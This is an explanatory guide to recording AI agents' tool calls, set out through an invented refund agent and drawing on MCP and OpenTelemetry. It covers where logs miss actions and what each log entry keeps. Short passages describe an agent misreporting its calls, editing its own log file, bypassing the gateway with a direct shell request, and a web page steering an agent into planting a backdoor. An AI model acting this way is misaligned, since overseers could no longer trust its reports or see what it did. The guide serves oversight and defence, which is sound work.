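# Tool-call logs at the gateway: what they show about an AI agent's work and what they miss

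## What an agent says, what it asked for, and what changed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using other software. It might look up an order, edit a file or send a payment, then read the result and choose the next step. The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function or program with given arguments. A separate program called the harness runs the agent by passing messages to the model, carrying out or forwarding its tool calls, and returning the results.

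A reviewer can judge an agent's work from three records. The self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, such as a closing summary. The tool-call log, which software writes as calls leave the agent, lists each call's tool name, arguments, response and time. The system state is the current contents of the files, databases and services that the tools act on. When the work goes well, all three agree, but they come from different sources, and each can be wrong about things that another gets right.

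### From the model to the stored data

*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how a model and the application around it handle tool calls. The application lists the available tools, each with a schema for its arguments. The model picks one and emits a request. The application's code runs the operation and puts the result in the next message to the model, and this repeats until the model replies without a request. The model receives the schema and the result but not the tool's code. It can describe sending an email without using a tool, but it needs one to send the email. OpenAI's *Functions* describes the same division of labor for OpenAI's agents, with an identifier on each call that links the result to the request.

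A tool's code may be in the harness or in a separate service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents call tools that separate servers offer. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, which is the application around the model (here, the harness), one or more clients inside the host that send requests, and the servers. An organization can also put a gateway between clients and servers, a service that forwards calls and can authorize and record them.

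Take an invented case. A customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived broken, and a support agent has to refund 40 dollars on order 1042. Its harness offers a tool named `issue_refund`, which one of the shop's own MCP servers provides. The call then passes through these hands:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message and the definition of `issue_refund`.
2. The model emits a tool call with the tool's name, the order number and the amount.
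3. The harness reads the call. It may pause to ask a member of staff, since the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.
4. The MCP client inside the harness packs the call into a standard request and sends it.
5. The gateway checks whether this agent may use this tool, writes a log entry, and forwards the request.
6. The tool server validates the arguments and sends a request of its own to the payment provider, the outside company that moves the money.
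7. The payment provider stores a refund against the payment for order 1042.
8. The response travels back along the same route to the model, which writes "Refund issued."

The request that the gateway forwards looks like this, without the metadata that a real one must carry:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 40, "currency": "USD" }
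  }
}
```

And this is the response:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refund R-77 created for order 1042: 40.00 USD" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The gateway handles both messages, but not the request that moves the money, which the tool server sends to the payment provider.

Tracing code can record some of this. OpenTelemetry is an open toolset for monitoring software, and its *Traces* documentation defines a span as one timed operation with named attributes and a trace as the linked set of spans for one piece of work. The refund conversation could be the top span, with the call to `issue_refund` beneath it and the tool server's request to the payment provider beneath that. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the July 2026 revision of the standard sets the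 names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that a single tree of spans can follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. This works only if every program along the way emits spans. An outside payment provider probably will not add its spans to the shop's trace, so the tree would end at the tool server's outgoing request.

### Three records of one refund

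In the ordinary case the invented refund leaves these records behind, and they agree.

| Record | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model | "Refund issued." |
| Tool-call log | The gateway | 10:15:02, `issue_refund`, order 1042, 40 USD. Response at 10:15:03: refund R-77 created, no error |
| System state | The payment provider | One refund, R-77, of 40.00 USD against the payment for order 1042 |

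The model writes its self-report from the text it has received, mainly the task and the tool results, and nothing forces the report to match the calls. The model can report a call it never made, omit one it did make, or misread an error. The report can also be wrong because a tool result was ambiguous. If `issue_refund` returns "ok" both when the provider has paid and when it has only queued the refund, the model cannot tell which happened. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) makes the general point that when two states require different actions but look identical through the interface, more reasoning by the model cannot guarantee the right decision. In that paper's benchmark, which varied the tool interface while keeping the task, model and failure fixed, a verification step corrected closing claims that disagreed with the resulting state.

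Software outside the model writes the tool-call log, so unlike the agent's self-report, the log does not depend on the model's accuracy or honesty. The log is first-hand evidence of the request, because the gateway copied the message it forwarded. It also reliably shows that the tool server returned "Refund R-77 created", but that text is the server's report of its own work. If a bug makes that report wrong, the log will contain the error.

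The log also has no entry for an action that did not pass through the gateway, and one entry may stand for many actions. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for monitoring agents from the operating system, gives the example of an agent that a malicious web page has steered into planting a backdoor. An application-level monitor records a successful "execute script" call, while a system monitor records a shell process writing to a file. Neither record on its own reveals the attack. The gap between the logged call and what happened is much narrower for a tool like `issue_refund`, which does one thing, than for a tool that runs whatever command the model composes. There may also be no log at all, since the Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that clients record tool usage for audit.

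The tools and the services behind them write the system state. For a refund, the payment provider is the system of record, meaning the system whose stored value is treated as correct. Its state is the best evidence of what is true now, but a rather poor guide to how it came about. Order 1042 may show a 40 dollar refund because the agent issued it, or because a colleague issued it by hand an hour earlier.

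A correct final value can also hide an earlier mistake. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran 32 small workflows three times each and planted faults in most of the runs, such as an update to the wrong order. Order updates left permanent audit entries, so a later correction could not erase the mistake. When a repair step followed each failed attempt, the share of runs with a correct final result rose from 25 to 99 percent, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50 percent. Someone who checked only the end state would therefore have wrongly passed about half the runs. Because the faults were planted, these figures don't measure how often agents err in practice.

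The log lies between the agent's self-report and the record of what changed, because a request reaches the gateway after the model has emitted it and before the tool has acted on it. A reader can check the words "Refund issued" against the log entry for order 1042 at 10:15:02, then use the order number, amount and time to look for the refund at the payment provider. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript contains both the model's prose and its tool calls, so anyone working from one has to separate the self-report from the tool calls first.

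### Four claims in "the agent refunded the customer"

The sentence "the agent refunded the customer" combines four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The agent may assert all four in its self-report, so the self-report is what needs testing.

| Claim | In the refund case | Record that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested the call | A request for `issue_refund` with order 1042 and 40 dollars left the harness | The tool-call log |
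| The tool server accepted it | The server returned a response with no error | The tool-call log, as far as the response is reliable |
| The software executed it as written | The payment provider received a request for 40 dollars on that order's payment | A record from the receiving side, such as the provider's own request log |
| The call had the intended effect | The provider holds one refund of 40 dollars for order 1042 | The system state |

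It takes some care to tell from a log whether a call succeeded. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, while a failure inside the tool, such as a broken business rule, comes back as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. A log that counted only protocol errors would therefore count the failed refund as a success. A server may also reply that it needs more input before it can complete the call or, under an optional extension, return a handle for work that will finish later. These replies aren't errors, but they don't mean the refund has gone through. In OpenAI's version, the application's own code sets a success flag on each result, so the flag is only as reliable as that code.

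Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, call the third claim intent-execution correspondence. It holds when the executed action matches the one the emitted call specifies under the tool's contract. They studied mostly shell commands, which pass through several programs that can each alter the text before it reaches its target. The usual record of a run includes the call and its result but not what each program in between received. The refund could go wrong in a similar way. A faulty conversion in the tool server might cause it to request a 40-cent refund from the provider when the call specified 40 dollars. If the response repeated the amount from the call, the log entry would look the same as one for a correct refund.

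Yang and colleagues define intent as the call the agent emitted, leaving out the user's goal, so that they can tell a changed call from a wrong one. This distinction matters for the fourth claim. If a customer wants a refund on a different order but the agent requests one for order 1024, the software can execute the call as written and the effect is still wrong. A reader can find this error in the log if they also have the customer's message with the right order number. A call can also appear to fail after it has taken effect, as when a response times out although the refund went through, and a repeated call pays the customer twice.

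A task can fail even when all four claims are true of every call. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no new slot. Every call can return a success code, and each does what its text specified. The log preserves the order of the calls, but a reader has to know the user's condition to notice that the order was wrong.

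The shop that runs the refund agent first has to choose where to record calls, because a call that never passes the recording point leaves no entry. Then it sets what each entry keeps, since nobody can later recover an argument that the gateway dropped. Next it checks the agent's report against the log, which takes little work. Finding where the log may be misleading takes longer and depends on what lies between the gateway and the stored data. Those weak points, and how serious a mistake would be, determine where the shop needs a postcondition check, a read-only query made after a call to test whether the intended effect holds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) allows such a check three results, true, false and unknown, the last for cases where the stored state is still inconclusive. For order 1042, the shop queries the payment provider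 for the number of refunds as well as the amount.

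## Choosing where to record tool calls

The shop's refund request passes through the harness, the gateway and the tool server, and each can log it. They don't receive the same calls, and a different team or company may run each one, so the shop should find out which of the agent's actions each program misses before relying on its log.

### Harness, gateway and tool server

The harness receives every call the model emits. It runs built-in tools itself, starts local tool servers and sends requests to remote ones, so tracing code there can record all of these calls in one format. It can also record calls that never leave the harness. If a staff member refuses the refund at the approval prompt, neither the gateway nor the tool server receives a request. Because the harness holds the customer's conversation, it can also label each call with a case number.

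Some tool calls come from a person's click rather than from the model. MCP Apps, an extension to the protocol, lets a server add buttons and forms to the chat window. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a click on one of these goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. The harness can distinguish a click from a model's request, but the two may look identical at the gateway.

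The main weakness of a harness log is that the developer or the agent may be able to tamper with it. On a laptop, the developer can turn logging off, and if the agent's shell runs under the same user account as the harness, the agent can edit the log file with a command. Immediately sending each entry to another machine reduces that risk. A company with six different agents also has to set up logging in six harnesses, some of which may offer no way to add tracing code.

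An organization's platform or security team usually runs the gateway, outside the agent's control, and one gateway can record the calls of many agents. Its log omits the customer's conversation and any calls that don't pass through the gateway. The gateway should also log the calls it blocks. Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, recommend logging every decision to allow or deny a call, because a denied call never reaches the tool that would otherwise have recorded it.

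The tool server receives requests from every client, including any that bypass the gateway. It is also the only one of the three programs that handles the request to the payment provider, so the shop can log the amount in the tool call beside the amount in the outgoing request. If the amounts match, that is evidence that the software executed the call as written. The server's log has no entries for calls that the harness or gateway stopped, or for calls to other servers. It also may not reliably identify the caller. Clients should send their name and version with each request, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify them, so the log should also record the account that the server authenticated. If an outside company runs the server, the shop can read the log only if that company agrees to share it.

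### Calls that do not pass through the gateway

MCP has two standard ways to carry messages. Streamable HTTP sends them over a network. With stdio, the harness starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages through its standard input and output, so they never pass through a network gateway. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), the protocol's designers originally had this local case in mind, with one desktop application talking to one local server. Some gateways can start local servers themselves and offer them over HTTP, as *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) mentions. The calls then pass through the gateway only if the harness connects to it instead of starting its own copy of the server.

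Built-in tools are functions inside the harness, so when an agent uses them to read a file, edit one or run a shell command, it sends no MCP request for the gateway to log. The gateway's log also omits calls to a remote server if the agent's configuration has the server's own address instead of the gateway's.

The shell tool causes the largest gap. If a coding agent runs `make release`, the harness log gains one entry with the command, its exit status and its output. The command may start a compiler, a test suite, a script that deletes old builds and a program that uploads the new one, but the log has no separate entries for these. Operating-system monitoring, such as AgentSight's, can list them.

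A shell can also do the work of other tools. If the support agent's environment holds the payment provider's key, a single `curl` command can send a refund request straight to the provider. That refund would be missing from the gateway's log of `issue_refund` calls, even though the log would be a complete and correct record of those calls.

### Listing an agent's tools and marking coverage

The shop can find these gaps by listing the agent's tools, one per row, and marking each point that records calls to that tool.

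1. Save the tool definitions that the harness sends to the model during a real run, under the agent's usual credentials. A configuration file may omit built-in tools and tools that the harness loads only when the model needs them.
2. Beside each tool, write where its code runs, who operates it, and the address or command by which the harness reaches it.
3. Mark the points that should record a call to the tool.
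4. Call each tool once with a harmless, recognizable argument, search every log for that argument, and correct the marks.
5. From the agent's own environment, send a request directly to each remote server. If the server answers, the gateway's mark holds only while nothing takes that route.

The address matters because tool names repeat. Nwodo and Garg describe a composite company, based on common patterns, with around 50 server endpoints and around 100 tools. One creative application has roughly seven endpoints for its test, staging and production versions. The list of connections doesn't show who owns an endpoint or whether it may handle live traffic.

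How long the list stays valid depends on the protocol version. Under the July 2026 revision, servers can vary the list by account or over time, but they are no longer allowed to vary it by connection or in response to earlier calls. Older servers could add tools during a run. Alexander gives the example of a database server whose `query` tool appears only after a call to `connect_database`. For older servers, the shop should save the list again at the end of the run.

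For an invented version of the support agent, the result might be this:

| Tool | Where its code runs | Harness log | Gateway log | Tool server log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | The shop's remote server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `track_parcel` | A courier's remote server, which the harness contacts directly | Yes | No | The courier's, if it keeps one |
| `search_manuals` | A local server that the harness starts | Yes | No | Only if the shop adds logging |
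| `write_file` | The harness | Yes | No | No separate server |
| `run_shell` | The harness, then any program the command starts | Command and output only | No | No separate server |

The gateway covers one tool out of five. Changing the courier's address in the configuration would let it cover `track_parcel` too. A support agent probably doesn't need `run_shell`, and removing that tool takes less work than monitoring it.

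### Linking the records of one task

Once the shop records tool calls at more than one point, it needs a way to collect all the entries for one refund. Order numbers and times help, but several calls may concern the same order within a few seconds. Tracing tools solve this by including an identifier in each request.

SEP-414, a proposal for the MCP specification that now has final status, settles where the identifier goes. Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, wrote down a practice that several tools had already adopted. They put the identifier in `_meta`, the part of a request that holds metadata, under the key `traceparent`. His example is an ordinary `tools/call` request that asks a tool named `get_weather` about New York, with this addition after the arguments:

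```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The value follows a format from the W3C, the body that sets web standards, and has four parts separated by hyphens.

| Part | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Which version of the format this is |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole trace; every span in it has the same one |
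| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The span from which this request came |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded this trace |

In the refund case, the harness opens a span for the `issue_refund` call and sends that span's ID as the parent ID. The gateway opens its own span beneath the harness's and replaces the parent ID with its own span's ID before forwarding the request. The tool server opens its span beneath the gateway's in the same way. The trace ID stays the same throughout, so one search finds all three spans, and the parent IDs show how they nest.

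All the programs have to use the same key, `traceparent`. Cole warns that if some wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead, traces and log correlation would break, so the specification exempts `traceparent` from its usual rule that metadata keys carry a prefix.

The specification reserves the key but doesn't require anyone to send it, and the link can break in several ways. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp instrumentation*, documentation for an agent framework, describes code that logs any error in adding the identifier and continues with the call, because telemetry must never make a tool call fail. This is sensible, but the call may go out without its identifier. On the server side, the MCP library for Ruby passes the keys through unchanged, and Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* leaves it to the server's author to connect them to a tracing system. Some organizations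 split the trace on purpose. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, from a company that sells tracing software, describes separate traces as useful when different teams manage the client and server. An organization that does this should at least copy the caller's trace ID into the server's log.

The trace ID also has to go into the log entry. Nwodo and Garg point out that tracing systems typically keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time, so a trace alone makes a poor audit record.

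A trace covers whatever the harness treats as one piece of work. If the harness starts a new trace for each customer message, a refund that takes four messages to settle has four trace IDs. SEP-414 also reserves the key `baggage`, which carries name-value pairs along with the trace, and the harness could use it to send a case number. Outside servers would also receive the case number, so it should contain nothing about the customer.

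### Grouping calls now that sessions are gone

Many existing logs group calls by session. Under the November 2025 revision of MCP, a client began with a handshake, and the server could return a session identifier that every later request carried in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session identifier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server that needs to keep state between calls returns an identifier for the client to pass back as an ordinary argument.

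Sessions never matched tasks well. In his proposal to remove sessions, Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call and that Claude.ai had done the same until recently. Most desktop programs and code editors opened one session at launch and kept it until they closed. A log grouped by session would therefore have split one refund conversation into single calls for some clients and merged a day's conversations for others.

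Alexander suggests grouping by the authenticated account or by an identifier on each request. An account works if each user has one, but if every conversation runs under a single service account, grouping by account puts them all together. For the shop, the trace ID is the better key, with the account beside it to show on whose authority the call ran. Some other candidates look suitable but aren't:

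- The `id` field of a request only has to differ from that sender's other unanswered requests, so the refund's `"id": 7` can come up again many times in a day.
- A network connection may carry unrelated requests, and the specification says that servers must not treat a connection as a conversation.
- The client's name is the same for every copy of the program.

One refund can also take several requests. When the server requests more input, the client resends the call with the answer and a new `id`. If the response stream breaks, the client must also resend the call with a new `id`. When the server returns a handle for unfinished work, the client polls `tasks/get` for progress, so a gateway that logs only `tools/call` will miss the final result. All these requests should carry the same trace ID if the harness treats them as one operation.

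Passing identifiers as arguments makes individual log entries easier to understand. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, one call selects an environment and a second call, `tail_logs(100)`, reads its logs. The second call's entry doesn't show whether the agent read from staging or production. If `tail_logs` took the environment's identifier as an argument, its entry would show which one the agent read from.

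### What a gateway can read in the headers

The same revision requires clients to repeat two fields of each tool call in the HTTP headers, beside the header that gives the protocol version. For the refund request, the two new ones are:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

Before this, a gateway had to parse the JSON body of every request to find out which tool it was for. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) gives this parsing as the reason for the change. Ordinary load balancers and rate limiters can act on headers, so the shop can now cap refunds at ten a minute with a header rule.

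Headers alone make a poor log, though. The order number, the amount and the `traceparent` value are in the request body, and the error flag is in the response body. A gateway that logged only headers would show that someone called `issue_refund` at 10:15:02, with nothing to connect the call to order 1042.

A server can also mark individual parameters in a tool's definition, and clients must then copy their values into headers that start with `Mcp-Param-`. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) limits this to text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The shop could expose the order number this way, but not an amount that may include cents, unless the tool took it as a whole number of cents. For an audit log, it is simpler to read the body. HTTPS encrypts headers and body together, so a gateway that can read the headers can also read the body.

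The headers can also be wrong if the server doesn't check them against the body. Under the new revision, a server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match the body. Older versions have no such rule, so a client could put `look_up_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body, and a log built from headers would name the wrong tool. The specification therefore recommends that a gateway which enforces rules based on these headers check the protocol version and reject older requests. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) suggests sending older traffic down a path that inspects the body instead of rejecting it.

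Gateways will probably handle both kinds of traffic for some time. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released updated TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries with the revision, but each client and server still has to adopt them. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was still rolling out in Claude products.

### Which point to use in three settings

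The choice follows from the coverage table. The main log belongs at a point that the organization controls and that records every tool that can change something. If two points qualify, the one the agent cannot alter is better. If no point qualifies, the organization has to combine logs from two points or take away the tools that neither covers.

For a coding agent on a laptop, the harness is the only suitable place to record tool calls, because most of the work goes through the built-in shell and file tools. The harness should send its log entries to another machine as it writes them. A gateway is still useful for any remote servers the agent calls, such as one that opens tickets or deploys code. Even with both, the log records only a shell command's text and output, so a reviewer who needs to know what the command changed has to check the files, the repository or the operating system's records.

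If a company's agent uses only remote MCP servers, the company can log tool calls in the harness or at the gateway. The gateway should hold the main log, with request and response bodies, because a separate team can run it and it serves every agent in the same way. This works only if the tool servers refuse requests from anywhere else. The harness should still add trace IDs, and it must keep its own record of calls that staff declined. For a tool that moves money, the company should also log on the tool server, where the outgoing request is available.

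When a vendor hosts the agent, the company usually controls neither the harness nor the vendor's built-in tools, such as web search or a code sandbox. It can control its own tool servers and any gateway it places in front of them, so the main log belongs there. Anthropic offers developers who publish a connector in its directory a dashboard with figures on adoption, errors, latency and usage by product. These figures can show that refund calls began to fail on Tuesday, but not which order a particular call refunded. Anthropic also has a research preview of tunnels that connect Claude to MCP servers inside a private network, so a company can keep both the server and its log in-house. For the vendor's built-in tools, the company depends on whatever records the vendor will export, and it should settle which records it will get before giving the agent work that relies on those tools.

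## Setting what each record contains

The shop next has to decide what each entry keeps. A common starting point is OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, a shared set of attribute names that lets one program read spans that another wrote. By default, they leave out the arguments and the response. A library that follows them may therefore record that the agent called `issue_refund` at 10:15:02, but not which order it named, the amount it requested or what the tool returned.

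### The OpenTelemetry span for a tool call

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span type named `execute_tool` with eight attributes, each with a requirement level for library authors to follow. At the "opt-in" level, a library should record the attribute only if its user switches it on.

| Attribute | Requirement level | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
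| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available | The identifier on the model's request |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended if available | The tool's description |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended if available | `function`, `extension` or `datastore` |
| `error.type` | Required if the operation ended in an error | A class of error, such as `timeout` |
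| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in | Order number, amount and currency |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in | What the tool returned |

Because tool names repeat across servers, a reader also needs the server's address. The table has no attribute for it, so the shop has to add one or take the address from another span.

The call ID links the span to the model's request in the conversation history. If the model requests two refunds in one turn and only one succeeds, the call ID identifies which one. It is different from the `"id": 7` in the MCP request. A standard `tools/call` request has no field for the call ID, so the gateway normally doesn't receive it and the harness has to record it.

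The tool description is part of the information the model had when it chose the tool. If a developer rewrote the description last week and refunds then started going wrong, the older spans still hold the earlier wording. The tool type is less useful. An `extension` calls outside services from the agent's side, a `function` runs in the client, and a `datastore` gives access to external data. These types don't distinguish tools that only read from tools that write, so the shop should mark that in its own list of tools.

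With both opt-in attributes switched on, the whole span for the refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool issue_refund",
  "trace_id": "9c1e4b7a02d85f3661b0ce47a8f2d913",
  "span_id": "3ad07c51e9b4268f",
  "parent_span_id": "b62f90e8174dca35",
  "kind": "INTERNAL",
  "start_time": "2026-10-05T10:15:02.114Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-05T10:15:03.020Z",
  "status": "UNSET",
  "attributes": {
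    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Rk2",
    "gen_ai.tool.description": "Refund part or all of an order",
    "gen_ai.tool.type": "extension",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "order_id": "1042", "amount": 40, "currency": "USD"
    },
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
      "content": [
        { "type": "text", "text": "Refund R-77 created for order 1042: 40.00 USD" }
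      ],
      "isError": false
    }
  }
}
```

A span's status is `UNSET` when no code has reported an error on it, which is also why `error.type` is absent. Without the opt-in settings, the last two attributes would also be missing, and they are the only ones that mention order 1042.

Even the full span covers only the request and the reply. None of its eight attributes records the account that made the call or a change of state, such as the refunded total before and after the call. The shop can add its own attributes, and the refund number R-77 is worth copying into one because a reviewer can look it up at the payment provider, though the number is still the tool server's report.

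Records of failed calls leave out more. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines the result attribute as what the tool call returned, "if any and if execution was successful". If the tool refuses the refund because the customer has already had most of the money back, the response contains the explanation, but a library that follows the definition strictly will omit it and record only a class of error. The shop's own log should keep the response whether the call succeeds or fails, since failed refunds are the ones most likely to need investigating.

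The arguments can also get into a trace through the messages that go to and from the model. OpenTelemetry has separate opt-in attributes for these messages, and the chat history in them includes earlier tool calls with their arguments and results. A shop that leaves `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` off but turns on message capture will still store the order number. Redaction therefore has to cover the messages as well as the tool span.

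### MCP spans and failures inside successful responses

The conventions for MCP, which are separate from `execute_tool`, describe a client span for the program that sends a request and a server span for the program that answers it. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers and clients, names its tool spans in the form `tools/call get_weather`, so the refund would be `tools/call issue_refund`. If the harness already has an `execute_tool` span open, the conventions recommend adding the MCP attributes to that span instead of opening another. If a library opens another anyway, a single refund gets an extra span, so a count of refunds should include only one type of span.

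Some of the MCP attributes fill gaps in the `execute_tool` table. A client span should carry the server's address, the protocol version and the type of connection. It should also carry the `id` of the MCP request, so that a reader can match the span to the gateway's entry. `error.type` holds the error code as text if the server returned a protocol error, and `tool_error` if the server returned a result with `isError` set to true.

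The second form exists because a failed tool can arrive inside a successful response. Here is the reply to another attempted refund, this time for more than the customer has left to claim:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refused: order 1042 has 15.00 USD left to refund" }
    ],
    "isError": true
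  }
}
```

The call produced no protocol error, because the server parsed the request, ran the tool and returned an answer, which was a refusal. Since the refusal comes back as a result, the model can read it and ask for 15 dollars instead or explain the limit to the customer. Apollo GraphQL documents the same behavior at the HTTP level for its MCP server, which runs database-style queries as tools. A failed tool returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so the client has to read the body to find the error.

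When a refusal arrives as a successful HTTP response with `isError` set, a gateway that logs only HTTP status codes will record it as a success, so the log has to include `isError` as a separate field.

| What happened | Protocol message | `isError` | `error.type` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool server created the refund | Result | false | None |
| The tool server refused the refund | Result | true | `tool_error` |
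| The payment provider timed out and the tool server reported it | Result | true | `tool_error` |
| The request had invalid parameters | Error | None | `-32602` |

Staff need to handle the two rows with `tool_error` differently. After a refusal, the shop can be fairly confident that no money moved, but after a timeout, the provider may have paid even though the tool server received no confirmation. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists a payment service timeout among its examples of this kind of error. Only the response text distinguishes the two cases, which is another reason to keep it.

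Libraries can also get the flag wrong. *OTEL*, an issue strawgate filed against FastMCP, compared the library's spans with the MCP conventions. The FastMCP client closed its span after receiving the response, and only then parsed the result, found `isError` and raised an exception, so the span never received an error status. The issue also found that `error.type` was missing everywhere and that the server span recorded a single exception twice. With that version, a dashboard counting failed client spans would have shown no failure for a refused refund, and one counting exceptions on the server would have shown two.

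According to FastMCP's later documentation, spans get an error status automatically, and server spans in particular mark failures. To test whether client spans now do so too, the shop can add a tool that always returns `isError`, call it once, and check the client span, the server span and the gateway's entry for that call. The test is worth repeating after each library upgrade, because a failed call without an error status looks the same as a successful one.

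### Conventions still in development

Of the eight attributes in the `execute_tool` table, OpenTelemetry marks only `error.type` as stable. The other seven are in development, so their names and rules can still change. According to Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the releases, version 1.39 added the MCP conventions and version 1.41 changed how libraries name the `execute_tool` span. The project then moved the work to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

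The MCP names also partly reflect an older version of the protocol. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* still includes an attribute for the session identifier and lists `ping` as a method name, though the July 2026 revision of MCP removed both. The list of method names doesn't include `tasks/get`, which clients use to check on unfinished work. Libraries may use values that aren't on the list, so two of them could record the same new method under different names.

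A version change can break a report without causing an error. OpenTelemetry asks libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old attribute names by default and to offer the newest ones through a setting. One trace can therefore contain old names from the harness and new ones from the tool server. FastMCP removed three attributes whose names began with `rpc.` after version 3.1, so an alert that searches for one of them no longer fires. Its documentation warns users to update any dashboard or alert that depended on them.

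For an audit log that has to last for years, the shop should define its own short list of field names and translate each library's attributes into them as entries arrive. Each entry should include the version of the conventions its source attributes followed. Then, if OpenTelemetry renames an attribute, the shop has to change only one translation, and the old entries stay readable.

MCP also had a logging feature. A server could send log messages to the client with `notifications/message`, and the client could set the minimum severity with `logging/setLevel`. The feature carried only the messages the server's author chose to write, at the level of detail the client asked for, so it was never an audit log. If a server refunded an order without writing a message about it, the refund would not appear. The Model Context Protocol project has since deprecated the feature, though it will keep working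 in versions of the specification released within a year of the deprecation. The project's *Deprecated features*, a page for users of the Python library, recommends ordinary logging on the server instead and notes that nothing in the protocol replaces the old feature.

### What existing records keep

Existing records differ a good deal in what they contain. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined one kind in detail, the transcripts that the coding agent VS Code Copilot had left on the first author's computer. The transcripts cover 45 sessions of real work from April to October 2026 and contain 20,577 tool executions. Khan and K S also built a prototype, Soei, that reads these transcripts and writes a smaller ledger for auditing.

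| Record | Arguments | Response | Caller | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry `execute_tool` span, default settings | No | Class of error only | No attribute | Not needed for content that it never stores |
| The same span with opt-in attributes | Yes | Yes, if the call succeeded | No attribute | Up to the operator |
| VS Code Copilot transcript | Yes | At least completion and a success flag | The session | None that kept credentials out |
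| Soei ledger | No content; file paths as hashes | Success, failure or no answer, with a time | The session | Before storage |

As a library, FastMCP leaves more to its users. It records the caller's identity in standard attributes that the `execute_tool` table lacks. For redaction, it advises developers not to put secrets, sensitive prompts or raw tokens in span attributes. This works only if every developer who adds an attribute follows the advice.

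None of the four rows would be enough for the refund agent. The default span and the Soei ledger would both show a successful call to `issue_refund` with no amount. The Copilot transcript would show the amount but identify the caller only by its session, while the shop needs the account under which the call ran. For a tool that moves money, the shop should keep these fields:

- the arguments as the gateway forwarded them
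- the full response, with `isError` as a separate field
- the account that the server authenticated
- the server's address and the tool's name
- the trace ID and the case number
- the version of the tool's definition

The last field, the version number of the tool's definition, is easy to forget. If the shop changes `issue_refund` in November so that `amount` is in cents, the value 40 means 40 dollars in an October entry and 40 cents in a December one. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording every tool definition by default because the definitions can be large. The shop can store each version once and log only its number with each call.

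### What redaction, truncation, sampling and external storage give up

A fuller log costs more to store and exposes more data if someone steals it. The shop can reduce the storage cost and the exposure in several ways, but each makes some later question impossible to answer.

| Choice | Benefit | What nobody can establish later from the log alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out arguments | Little private data in the log | Which order and how much the agent asked for |
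| Leave out responses | Smaller entries | Which refund number to look up, and why a call failed |
| Replace a value with a hash | A reader can still see that two values match | The original value, unless the shop keeps a separate key or list |
| Truncate long values | A limit on the size of each entry | Whether something was in the part that the shop cut |
| Keep a sample of calls | Less to store | Whether a call with no entry ever happened |
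| Store content elsewhere | Separate access rules for sensitive data | The content, once the other store has deleted it |

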